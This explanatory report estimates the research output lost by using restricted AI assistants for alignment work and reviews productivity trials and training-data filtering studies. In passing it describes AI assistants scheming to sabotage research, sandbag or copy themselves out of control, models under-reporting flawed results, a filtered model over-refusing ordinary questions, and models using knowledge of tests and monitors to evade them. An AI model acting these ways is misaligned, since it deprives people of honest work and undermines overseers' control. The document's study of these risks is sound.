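# How much alignment research is lost by using restricted AI assistants instead of full frontier models

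## What a restricted research assistant is and what it is compared with

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. AI companies increasingly want AI models to do part of this work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives one reason in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026): frontier models now help build their successors, which raises the question of how alignment can keep up.

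The most capable AI research assistant is also likely to be the most dangerous. It may know how to break into computers or design a virus, and its developer may not be sure that it would do safety research honestly. The developer can instead use a restricted assistant, which is a model with some knowledge, autonomy or subject area deliberately removed or blocked. The comparison is with the full model, which is the developer's most capable model without that restriction. The restricted assistant will probably get less research done, and how much less depends on what the developer takes away and which kind of alignment research the team needs.

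### How developers build a model, and what alignment researchers do all day

Restrictions can be applied at different stages of a model's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. A developer first collects and cleans a very large amount of text and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually learns broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model for use by training it further on examples from a particular field, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a good deal of human labour.

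Finally, the developer surrounds the model with other software. Some of it screens the model's inputs and outputs. Other software, called scaffolding, gives the model tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer. With these tools the model can work as an agent, which means it carries out many steps, such as writing code, running it, reading the error and trying again, without a person approving each one. The same model can also serve as a question-answering model, which only returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it.

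Much of the daily work in alignment suits an agent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), lists coding, running experiments, designing evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures). *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, an older description of an OpenAI researcher's day, adds comments on colleagues' projects, a meeting about which experiment to run next, and an interface for contractors who supply data. Speed matters a lot. According to *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a researcher is doing really well if they can tell their supervisor whether an idea worked the day after it came up in conversation.

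Other parts of the job look quite different. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment research into four kinds of task:

- carrying out a specified piece of work, such as running a set of standard tests on a new model
- open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear
- turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" well enough that a test for it would test the right thing
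- judging which research directions deserve the effort

Africa thinks that AI is rapidly automating work that is already specified, and that precise questions and good judgement are now scarce. If so, an assistant that is somewhat slower at coding may reduce a team's research output less than its coding scores suggest, because coding no longer limits the research.

### Four ways to restrict a model

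A developer can filter knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), for example, filters individual tokens, the word-sized fragments in which a model reads text. In "unlearning", developers instead try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, but current methods fail after a few steps of hostile retraining.

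A developer can also remove autonomy and keep only a question-answering model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without acting in the world.

Another option is to confine the assistant to one domain. The nearest existing examples are systems specialised for mathematics, such as Google's Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. An alignment team might want a similar system that only proves theorems about oversight methods.

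Lastly, a developer can leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate AI system that detects certain requests and stops the model from answering them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 answers some of them for approved users.

These restrictions protect against different things. Only filtering produces a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, and the developer has to choose it before the most expensive stage of training. A classifier limits what malicious users can get from the model without reducing its abilities, so it does almost nothing to stop the model from sabotaging the research it is doing. Removing autonomy helps against sabotage because a person decides whether to act on what the model writes, but a malicious user can still read it.

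It is also unclear how cleanly any of these cuts can be made. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in 2026, leaves open whether filtering can limit unsafe abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, giving offensive hacking and defensive security as an example. Research skill may have the same problem. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that poor reasoning about messy concepts, and unreliability where no correct answer is available, hold back both alignment research and general AI research. The post is a warning to people who want to improve those skills for safety, but the overlap also matters for restriction, because a developer who removed the skills that let a model speed up AI development would probably remove much of what made it useful for alignment.

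### Why accept a weaker assistant

Developers worry that people will misuse a full model and that the model itself will scheme. Anthropic says that models of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 class have reached a threshold where they present significant risks, and its safeguards against misuse focus on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming assistant could sabotage the research, withhold good work it could do, or copy itself out of its developer's control.

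If an assistant is scheming, it can do less harm when it is less capable. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post on the site of the safety group Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny consider a future in which AIs do virtually all safety work and make the strategic decisions. They think it is safest to hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. They also allow for trusting AIs on some tasks while people keep control of others. Their argument supports using a weaker assistant only down to the minimum capability required, because an assistant below that level cannot do the job.

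How much research is lost depends heavily on whether useful alignment research requires the same properties that make a model dangerous. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that it does. He argues that scheming requires an agent that plans, understands its own situation and has long-term goals. An assistant studying the inside of another model may need little of this, since it can work on a short-term task without caring about the field's future. Carlsmith also reports the opposite view, that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would be a schemer by default. If that view is right, a developer cannot remove the danger without also losing the model's ability to do such science.

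### Carlsmith's goal, and the research people can check

The goal in Carlsmith's essay is AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It can be no harder to achieve than an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), because an aligned superintelligence would meet the same standard. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. People could still be part of the process, since their supervision may help keep the work safe.

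Most restricted assistants would be unable to do "all the cognitive tasks". Carlsmith still sees value in partial automation, and he expects developers to mix methods, perhaps using non-agentic AIs for some kinds of research and closely checked agents for others.

Apart from scheming, he worries most about evaluation. If people can tell good research from bad, they can train a model on that judgement and keep adjusting until the work is good. Otherwise, the model may learn to exploit their biases or cheat on their tests. The easiest tasks to evaluate have a single number to improve, such as how often a model cheats when writing code. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studies alignment problems of this sort, partly because public benchmarks already exist for deception and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

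Empirical alignment research is somewhat harder to judge. Carlsmith compares it to ordinary science, in which researchers run an experiment, argue about what it means, and derive a prediction that the next experiment can test. One of his examples is a study in which training on insecure computer code made language models notably misaligned. Conceptual alignment research can't be tested this way at the time someone has to judge it. His examples include early proposals for having AIs debate each other, attempts to formalise what an agent is, and overall safety strategies. The distinction depends on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it took. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it made testable predictions, so it would not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense.

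He is more hopeful about automating empirical alignment research for two reasons. First, people have a good record of judging empirical work. Physics and biology have made clear progress and reached broad agreement, while philosophers and futurists still disagree. Second, alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study. They can look inside a model and run experiments at the speed of computers, often with less computing power than capabilities research needs. Empirical research can also help with conceptual research. For instance, a team could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. If they can, that is some evidence that people can supervise work they can't judge directly.

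Bowkis and colleagues think that the empirical side is less safe than this suggests. In automated red teaming, the agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did, so the result is less clear than it looks. The agent may also make mistakes that a person would not. In one of their examples, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The more general problem is that nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so experiments measure stand-ins, and someone has to judge how much the stand-ins reveal.

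This objection weakens Carlsmith's distinction but doesn't remove it, because another researcher can rerun a flawed experiment from its code and data but has only an argument to examine when a strategy is flawed.

The alignment research that people can check best also involves the most running of code, so a loss of autonomy should hurt it most. A question-answering model should lose less on conceptual work, which produces text, but people are worst at judging the quality of that work. Filtering a model's training data could also remove knowledge that the research needs. Carlsmith grants that alignment research draws on human psychology, game theory and computer security, which a cautious developer might want to keep from a model. Keeping them out would require a substantial departure from normal pre-training, and he thinks the extra risk of using models that already know these subjects is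 worth taking.

### The choice of baseline

Whether a restricted assistant seems worth using depends on what the developer would otherwise do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team has two years before a much more powerful model arrives. The full model would let the team work four times as fast as it could unaided, and the restricted assistant would let it work twice as fast.

| What the team uses | Research done in two years, in years of unaided work |
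|---|---|
| Full model throughout | 8 |
| Restricted assistant for one year, then the full model | 6 |
| No AI for one year, then the full model | 5 |
| Restricted assistant throughout | 4 |
| No AI throughout | 2 |

A team using the restricted assistant does half as much research as it would with the full model, and twice as much as it would with no AI help. The team could instead wait, doing more safety work first and using the full model later. If it works unaided for a year and then switches to the full model, it does more research than if it had used the restricted assistant throughout, but it does less if the wait is longer than 16 months.

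"No AI help" is the right comparison for a developer that would otherwise trust only people, but not for one whose staff already use older models every day. Carlsmith thinks trusting only people would make sense for a while if the world had a great deal of time, which he does not expect. Waiting is a sensible baseline if further safety work would make the full model acceptable and no competitor forces the developer to act before then. The developer can also use the restricted assistant during the wait, as in the second row of the table, which would shorten the wait if the assistant speeds up the safety work.

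The main baseline is the full model. The developer already has it and could use it immediately, so this comparison shows most directly how much research is lost to the restriction. The measure is output loss, the share of the full model's research output that the developer gives up by using the restricted assistant. It leaves out any harm that the restriction prevents, so a large output loss does not by itself make the restriction a mistake.

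## Turning a loss of ability into a loss of research output

To calculate the loss in research output, a developer has to know how much each assistant speeds up the team. The usual measure is the research multiplier, which is how many times faster a team produces the same research with an assistant than without one. An assistant speeds up some tasks far more than others, so the developer has to calculate the multiplier from the speedup on each of the team's tasks, not from the model's test scores.

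### From hours to a multiplier

The calculation starts with how the team divides its time when it has no AI help. Each task's share of that time is divided by the speedup, meaning how many times faster the task goes with the assistant. These results add up to the fraction of the original time that the whole project now takes, and the multiplier is one divided by that fraction:

multiplier = 1 / (sum of each task's share of time ÷ its speedup)

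Computer engineers call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program will run if they improve one part of it.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an alignment team spends 50% of its time on engineering, 20% on ideas and design, 15% on reading and writing, and 15% on checking results. The full model makes engineering 5 times as fast, ideas and design 1.3 times as fast, and reading and writing twice as fast. It does not speed up checking.

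Three restricted assistants are available. The first is a lightly filtered model that is slightly worse than the full model at engineering, with a speedup of 4.5. The second helps only with engineering, where it is as good as the full model. The third only answers questions, and its engineering speedup is only 2 because a person has to run all the code and report the errors back. The table shows how many hours a project that takes 100 hours without AI would take with each assistant.

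| Invented example, in hours | No AI | Full model | Lightly filtered | Engineering help only | Question-answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 | 10 | 11.1 | 10 | 25 |
| Ideas and design | 20 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 20 | 15.4 |
| Reading and writing | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Checking | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 47.9 | 49.0 | 60 | 62.9 |
| Research multiplier | 1 | 2.09 | 2.04 | 1.67 | 1.59 |
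| Output loss | 52% | 0% | 2% | 20% | 24% |

The lightly filtered model reduces research output very little because engineering takes only 10 of the team's 47.9 hours when the full model is helping, and slowing that work somewhat adds about an hour. The engineering-only assistant is as good at engineering as the full model, but the team loses 20% of its output because people have to do all the thinking, reading and writing without help.

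The slowest tasks limit the multiplier. If the full model did all the engineering instantly, the project would still take 37.9 hours, so the multiplier could not exceed 2.64. Doubling the engineering speedup from 5 to 10 would raise the multiplier from 2.09 to 2.33. Halving the time spent on checking would raise it from 2.09 to 2.48, even though checking originally took the team much less time than engineering.

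The shares of time matter as much as the speedups. If engineering took up 70% of the team's time and the other tasks shrank in proportion, the team would lose 36% of its output by using the question-answering model. If engineering took up 30%, it would lose 13%.

### Why a benchmark gap is not an output gap

A model that scores 50% lower on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, does not necessarily do 50% less research.

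The system card for Mythos 5 (the report its developer, Anthropic, published about the model) describes a test in which models were asked to speed up the training of a small language model. On average, Mythos 5 made the training run 69.6 times as fast, and Opus 4.8, the older model that answers Fable 5's blocked requests, made it run 32.6 times as fast. These figures measure how much faster the finished program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. If we used them as the engineering speedups in the example anyway, engineering would take 0.7 hours with Mythos 5 and 1.5 hours with Opus 4.8, and the output loss would be 2%.

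How much research is lost also depends on what causes the gap in scores. Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, mostly because it tended to stop after one round of improvements and judge the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so a researcher who told it to keep going might recover much of the difference. Anthropic also discovered that it had been running the test on whatever type of processor was available. When it standardized the hardware, the score of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, rose from 42.4 to 60.8.

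Benchmarks can hide gaps between models as well as exaggerate them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the real tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A developer that compared a restricted assistant with the full model only on benchmarks could miss a similar gap.

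### Teams change what they do when work gets cheaper

Teams change their mix of work when some tasks become faster, but the formula holds that mix fixed. If experiments take a fifth of the time, researchers will probably run more of them for each idea.

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, starts from this figure and assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding. An eightfold rise would be impossible if code and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, because even instant coding would free only half of researchers' time and so could at most double the amount of code.

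He therefore uses other formulas from economics. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function, which allows a team to make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. The multiplier is the product of each task's speedup raised to the power of its share of time. If coding takes up half the team's time, an eightfold speedup in coding gives a multiplier of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The two methods give the following results for the invented team.

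| Invented example: output loss | Fixed proportions | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly filtered | 2% | 5% |
| Engineering help only | 20% | 14% |
| Question-answering | 24% | 37% |

With fixed proportions, confining the assistant to engineering reduces research output almost as much as removing its autonomy. With Cobb-Douglas, removing autonomy reduces output far more than confining the assistant to engineering, because fast engineering is more valuable to a team that can use a lot of it.

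Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. AI may also write longer code for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold figure by Kwa's central figure of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy", still leaves 4.4 times as much code, more than fixed proportions allow.

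Researchers also make things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. A 20-fold speedup on such work adds little if the work is only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. After considering these problems, he still estimates that the gain per researcher from coding agents at Anthropic is around 2.5 times.

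The invented team probably loses between 24% and 37% of its research output by using a question-answering model. Fixed proportions are still the easier starting point, because the inputs are hours that a team can log.

### Trials of AI coding tools

The best way to measure a speedup is to randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) did this with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on mature software projects they had known for an average of five years. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

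The result is dated, because it concerns the tools of early 2025, and it covers only developers who already knew their code extremely well. It is still a useful warning about self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). In the formula, these are speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, though both confidence intervals include no effect.

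METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true speedup was probably higher. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some too. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Some ran agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

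A company could measure its own output loss directly, and avoid part of this trouble, by assigning each task at random to the full model or the restricted assistant. Developers would have AI help either way, so fewer of them should refuse. The company would still have to account for agents running in parallel and for people saving their hardest tasks for the better model.

Using the wrong shares of time causes a related error, because the formula needs the shares from before the team had AI. In the example, engineering falls from 50% of the team's time to 21% once it uses the full model. If a manager logged hours after that change and put those shares into the formula, the full model's multiplier would be 1.47 instead of 2.09. Epoch AI has published a list of more than 60 AI research tasks in six categories that a team could use as a template for a time log. Its ratings, from 0 to 5, describe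 how far AI automates each task, so the team would still have to measure the speedups itself.

### What developers say about their own speedup

Anthropic asked its staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not saying what the question was or how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

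Overstating an assistant's speedup can greatly change the estimated loss. If the invented team reported an engineering speedup of 5 from the full model when the true speedup was 3, the estimated loss from switching to the question-answering model would be 24%, while the real loss would be 13%. More of the error would cancel out if people exaggerated the help from both assistants by the same factor.

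Anthropic's other internal measures combine estimates of productivity with records of how much staff use AI and what they produce. In the Mythos 5 system card, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged from these measures that the gain was "well short of" a lasting doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress. It described the gain as substantial on specific, well-scoped tasks, and concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment. When METR tested the model before release, it noticed the same weakness in judgment on an open-ended research task, where Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

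This uneven pattern is why each task gets its own speedup, but the overall gain has also grown since June. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speedup that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic had written in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

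METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence it relied on most.

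When a company doubles the pace at which it improves its models, the doubling applies to capabilities research, on tasks with clear answers, and depends on how many chips the company has. It is therefore also not a research multiplier of 2 for an alignment team.

### How much AI helps with ideas

Much less evidence exists on ideas and design than on engineering. The most direct test is Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026). They chose a recent paper that the models had never seen, which introduced a way for an AI to teach itself from its previous mistakes. They then asked two models to each invent a training method that beat an existing baseline, and compared the improvements with the paper's. Each model worked alone, without internet access, and had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used for training).

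GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the two methods at similar running times, it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups, if at all. A person therefore had to check every result.

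GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the study and had probably seen the paper in training, but neither matched the original method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad experiments. So carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one.

The test covers one paper, and the agent must do the whole project without human involvement. A researcher who supplies the idea and corrects the agent may get much more from the same model. Even so, the results suggest using a low speedup for ideas and design, perhaps close to 1. If the full model gives the invented team no help with ideas, the output loss from the question-answering model falls only from 24% to 22%. The loss from confining the assistant to engineering falls from 20% to 12.5%, because the full model now helps less outside engineering.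 A developer considering a domain restriction therefore has more reason to find out how good its full model is at ideas.

### When chips limit the research

Faster researchers also need computing power to run their experiments. Kwa uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI and compute is the computing power available for research. With compute held fixed, research labour would have to speed up about 3.5 times to double the pace of progress.

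Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for researchers who become faster, and that counting this growth in compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to below half. If AI labour explains half of a doubling (a factor of about 1.4), the labour speedup is about 1.9 instead of 3.5. The multiplier of 2.09 is invented, but it is reasonable to work with because it lies near the lower end of that range.

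In the same model, if the invented team has a fixed amount of compute, the full frontier model speeds up its progress by a factor of 1.50 and the question-answering model by 1.29. The output loss falls from 24% to 14%, because researchers lose some of the full model's extra speed while they wait for experiments to finish.

A strict limit on chips can remove the loss altogether. Suppose the team can't do more than 1.5 times its unaided research before it runs out of chips. Every assistant in the example has a multiplier above 1.5, so the team would produce the same output with any of them and could use the question-answering model without losing any research.

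This matters most for safety teams that train large models or compete with capabilities teams for chips. Teams that study small models or the internals of existing models are less likely to run short of chips, so their loss should be closer to the original 24%.

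## Measuring what filtered training data takes away

The hypothetical team lost only 2% of its output by using a lightly filtered model because, in the example, filtering made the model only slightly worse at engineering. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 help judge that assumption. Most of them remove knowledge of biology or medicine from small models.

### How developers filter training data

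To keep a subject out of a model, a developer first has to find text about it in the training data, which can run to hundreds of millions of documents. Software labels the text as wanted or unwanted. The developer removes the unwanted text, usually replaces it with more wanted text to keep the total the same, and trains a model from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from training data. The first stage used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the data without further checks, so screening them took very little compute. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 examples, then checked whether each remaining document was actually about the dangerous subject.

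Building and running this filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, or 0.61% in a version that used the classifier only for the last phase of training. The main drawbacks of filtering are therefore the knowledge that the model never gains and, if the developer also wants an unfiltered model, the need for a second training run.

Filtering whole documents, however, also removes a lot of unrelated text. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used educational web pages as training data, and only about 23% of those pages contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of the pages, but about half of the text on the flagged pages had nothing to do with medicine. Filtering single tokens keeps most of that unrelated text. The developer keeps the page and either lets the model read the medical words without training it to predict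 them, or replaces them with a placeholder.

### Comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin

To measure the effect of a filter, a developer can train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, then test both on the removed subject, on harmless subjects close to it, and on unrelated tasks. Scores on the removed subject show whether the filter worked, and the other scores show what else the model lost.

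O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless questions related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The table gives scores for an unfiltered model and four filtered ones. Random guessing would score 25% in the first three results columns.

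| Filter in main training, then in the final phase | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list, then word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages, then both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
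| Both stages, then word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters removed most of the dangerous knowledge that the harder version could detect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the filtered models scored between 0.1 and 1.8 points lower than the unfiltered model. On average across the general tests, one filtered model did slightly worse and three did better.

The improvements come mostly from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. One filtered model gained seven points on it. Removing biology text is unlikely to make a model better at this test, so scores probably vary by a few points depending on the replacement text or on chance. If so, the experiment could not have detected a loss of a point or two.

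Anthropic found similarly small side effects in August 2025, when it filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, and its scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the small side effects are less impressive because the filter removed only about a third of the harmful knowledge that the test could detect.

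### Damage to neighbouring subjects

A filter is most likely to do unwanted damage near the boundary of the removed subject. Rathi and Radford studied this by trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They set the boundary partly by definition, counting virology and neurology as medicine but not psychiatry or public health.

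The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams after filtering. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. In a separate comparison on smaller models, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did when both harmed medical performance equally.

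They describe the loss of medical ability as a slowdown in computation, based on how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text as accurately as the filtered one. For the largest models, it would have needed about one 7,000th of what the filtered model used with token removal, and about one 30th with document filtering. These figures apply only to medical text, and don't mean that the filtered model is 7,000 times worse at anything a researcher does.

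The slowdown also increased with model size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. The damage grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

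If the trend continues, a team that needs the removed subject will fall further behind with each larger model, while other teams may barely notice. Rathi and Radford think the trend could also reverse. A capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool.

How a model behaves when it lacks knowledge also matters. When asked how adults get botulism, one filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A frontier model would hopefully not do this, but researchers have to spend time finding the mistake in any confident wrong answer. Rathi and Radford also trained their models to decline medical questions. The model with document filtering then declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, which would be a serious nuisance in a research assistant. The models with token filtering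 did not have this problem.

### Removing the knowledge after training

A developer with a finished model would rather remove knowledge from it than train another one. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which trains a model further so that dangerous text no longer produces the usual activity inside the model. Circuit breaking lowered scores on general tests about as little as filtering did.

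Other methods have worse side effects. O'Brien and colleagues decided against testing one called TAR, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Anthropic likewise warns that, with existing unlearning methods, it can be hard to remove harmful content completely without impairing something else.

O'Brien and colleagues gave their models biology questions along with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, while the models with circuit breaking often failed. Filtering is therefore weaker protection than circuit breaking against someone with a search engine, but a researcher can restore much of what a filtered assistant lacks by giving it the right paper.

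Circuit breaking also lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. An alignment team that adapts its assistant to its own code and documents could therefore undo the restriction by accident. Rathi and Radford tested how well RMU, a different unlearning method, withstood deliberate retraining. For their largest model, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing token removal.

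### From test scores to research output

None of these experiments measured research output, and the models were too weak to produce any. An unfiltered model that scores 45% on MMLU can't run an alignment experiment, so nobody could test whether filtering slows that work. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't train their models to follow instructions or work as agents. They acknowledge that removing so much data may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

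An average score can also hide which tasks the loss affects. The invented team's project takes 47.9 hours with the full model. If 10 of the 50 hours it would spend on engineering without AI require knowledge that the filter removed, and the filtered assistant is useless for that part, then that part takes 10 hours with the filtered assistant instead of 2 with the full model. The project grows to 55.9 hours, and the output loss is 14%, even though the filtered assistant is as good as the full model at everything else.

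If the researchers can supply the missing knowledge as documents, the loss is much smaller. With a speedup of 3 instead of 5 on that part of the work, the project takes 49.2 hours and the output loss is about 3%. A developer should list the tasks that involve the removed subject and time them separately, with and without documents.

Most alignment teams could also do without biology easily, unless they test models for dangerous biological knowledge. Hacking would be harder to give up. It borders on ordinary programming as biology borders on medicine, so any damage to neighbouring subjects would probably be to engineering, the work that AI speeds up most. We can't estimate the size of that damage from the experiments on biology and medicine.

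### Filtering out writing about AI safety

Some proposals would filter out writing about AI itself, the material an alignment team most needs its assistant to know. One reason is the worry that models imitate the misbehaving AIs described in their training data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They removed most discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of other non-human minds, together about 9% of the main training data. They then gave the models scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. On questions based on articles about AI, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

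Tice and colleagues got a better result by leaving the training data unfiltered and adding invented documents in which AIs behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data, and the rate fell to 9%. On questions based on textbooks, for which they had written no such documents, the rates were 40% without filtering, 22% with filtering and 6% with the added documents. Adding documents lowered the average score across seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. O'Brien, who also worked on this study, later said the benefit of filtering was too modest for the team to make it a central recommendation.

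Filtering may be a poor way to change how a model behaves. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried to remove traits such as confusion about the date by filtering post-training examples. Removing examples often failed, but in some cases keeping the same prompts and having a different model write the answers worked. *Deep Ignorance* offers the possible explanation that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no specialised knowledge and can arise without such documents.

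The case for filtering is stronger for facts, because a scheming model could use detailed knowledge of its tests and monitors to get around them. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) argues that developers should consider filtering details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods. As evidence that models already use such knowledge, Cam cites reports that GLM-5.3 considered how its actions might shape its later behaviour through training, and that Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces behaviour. Cam admits that the case for filtering still relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

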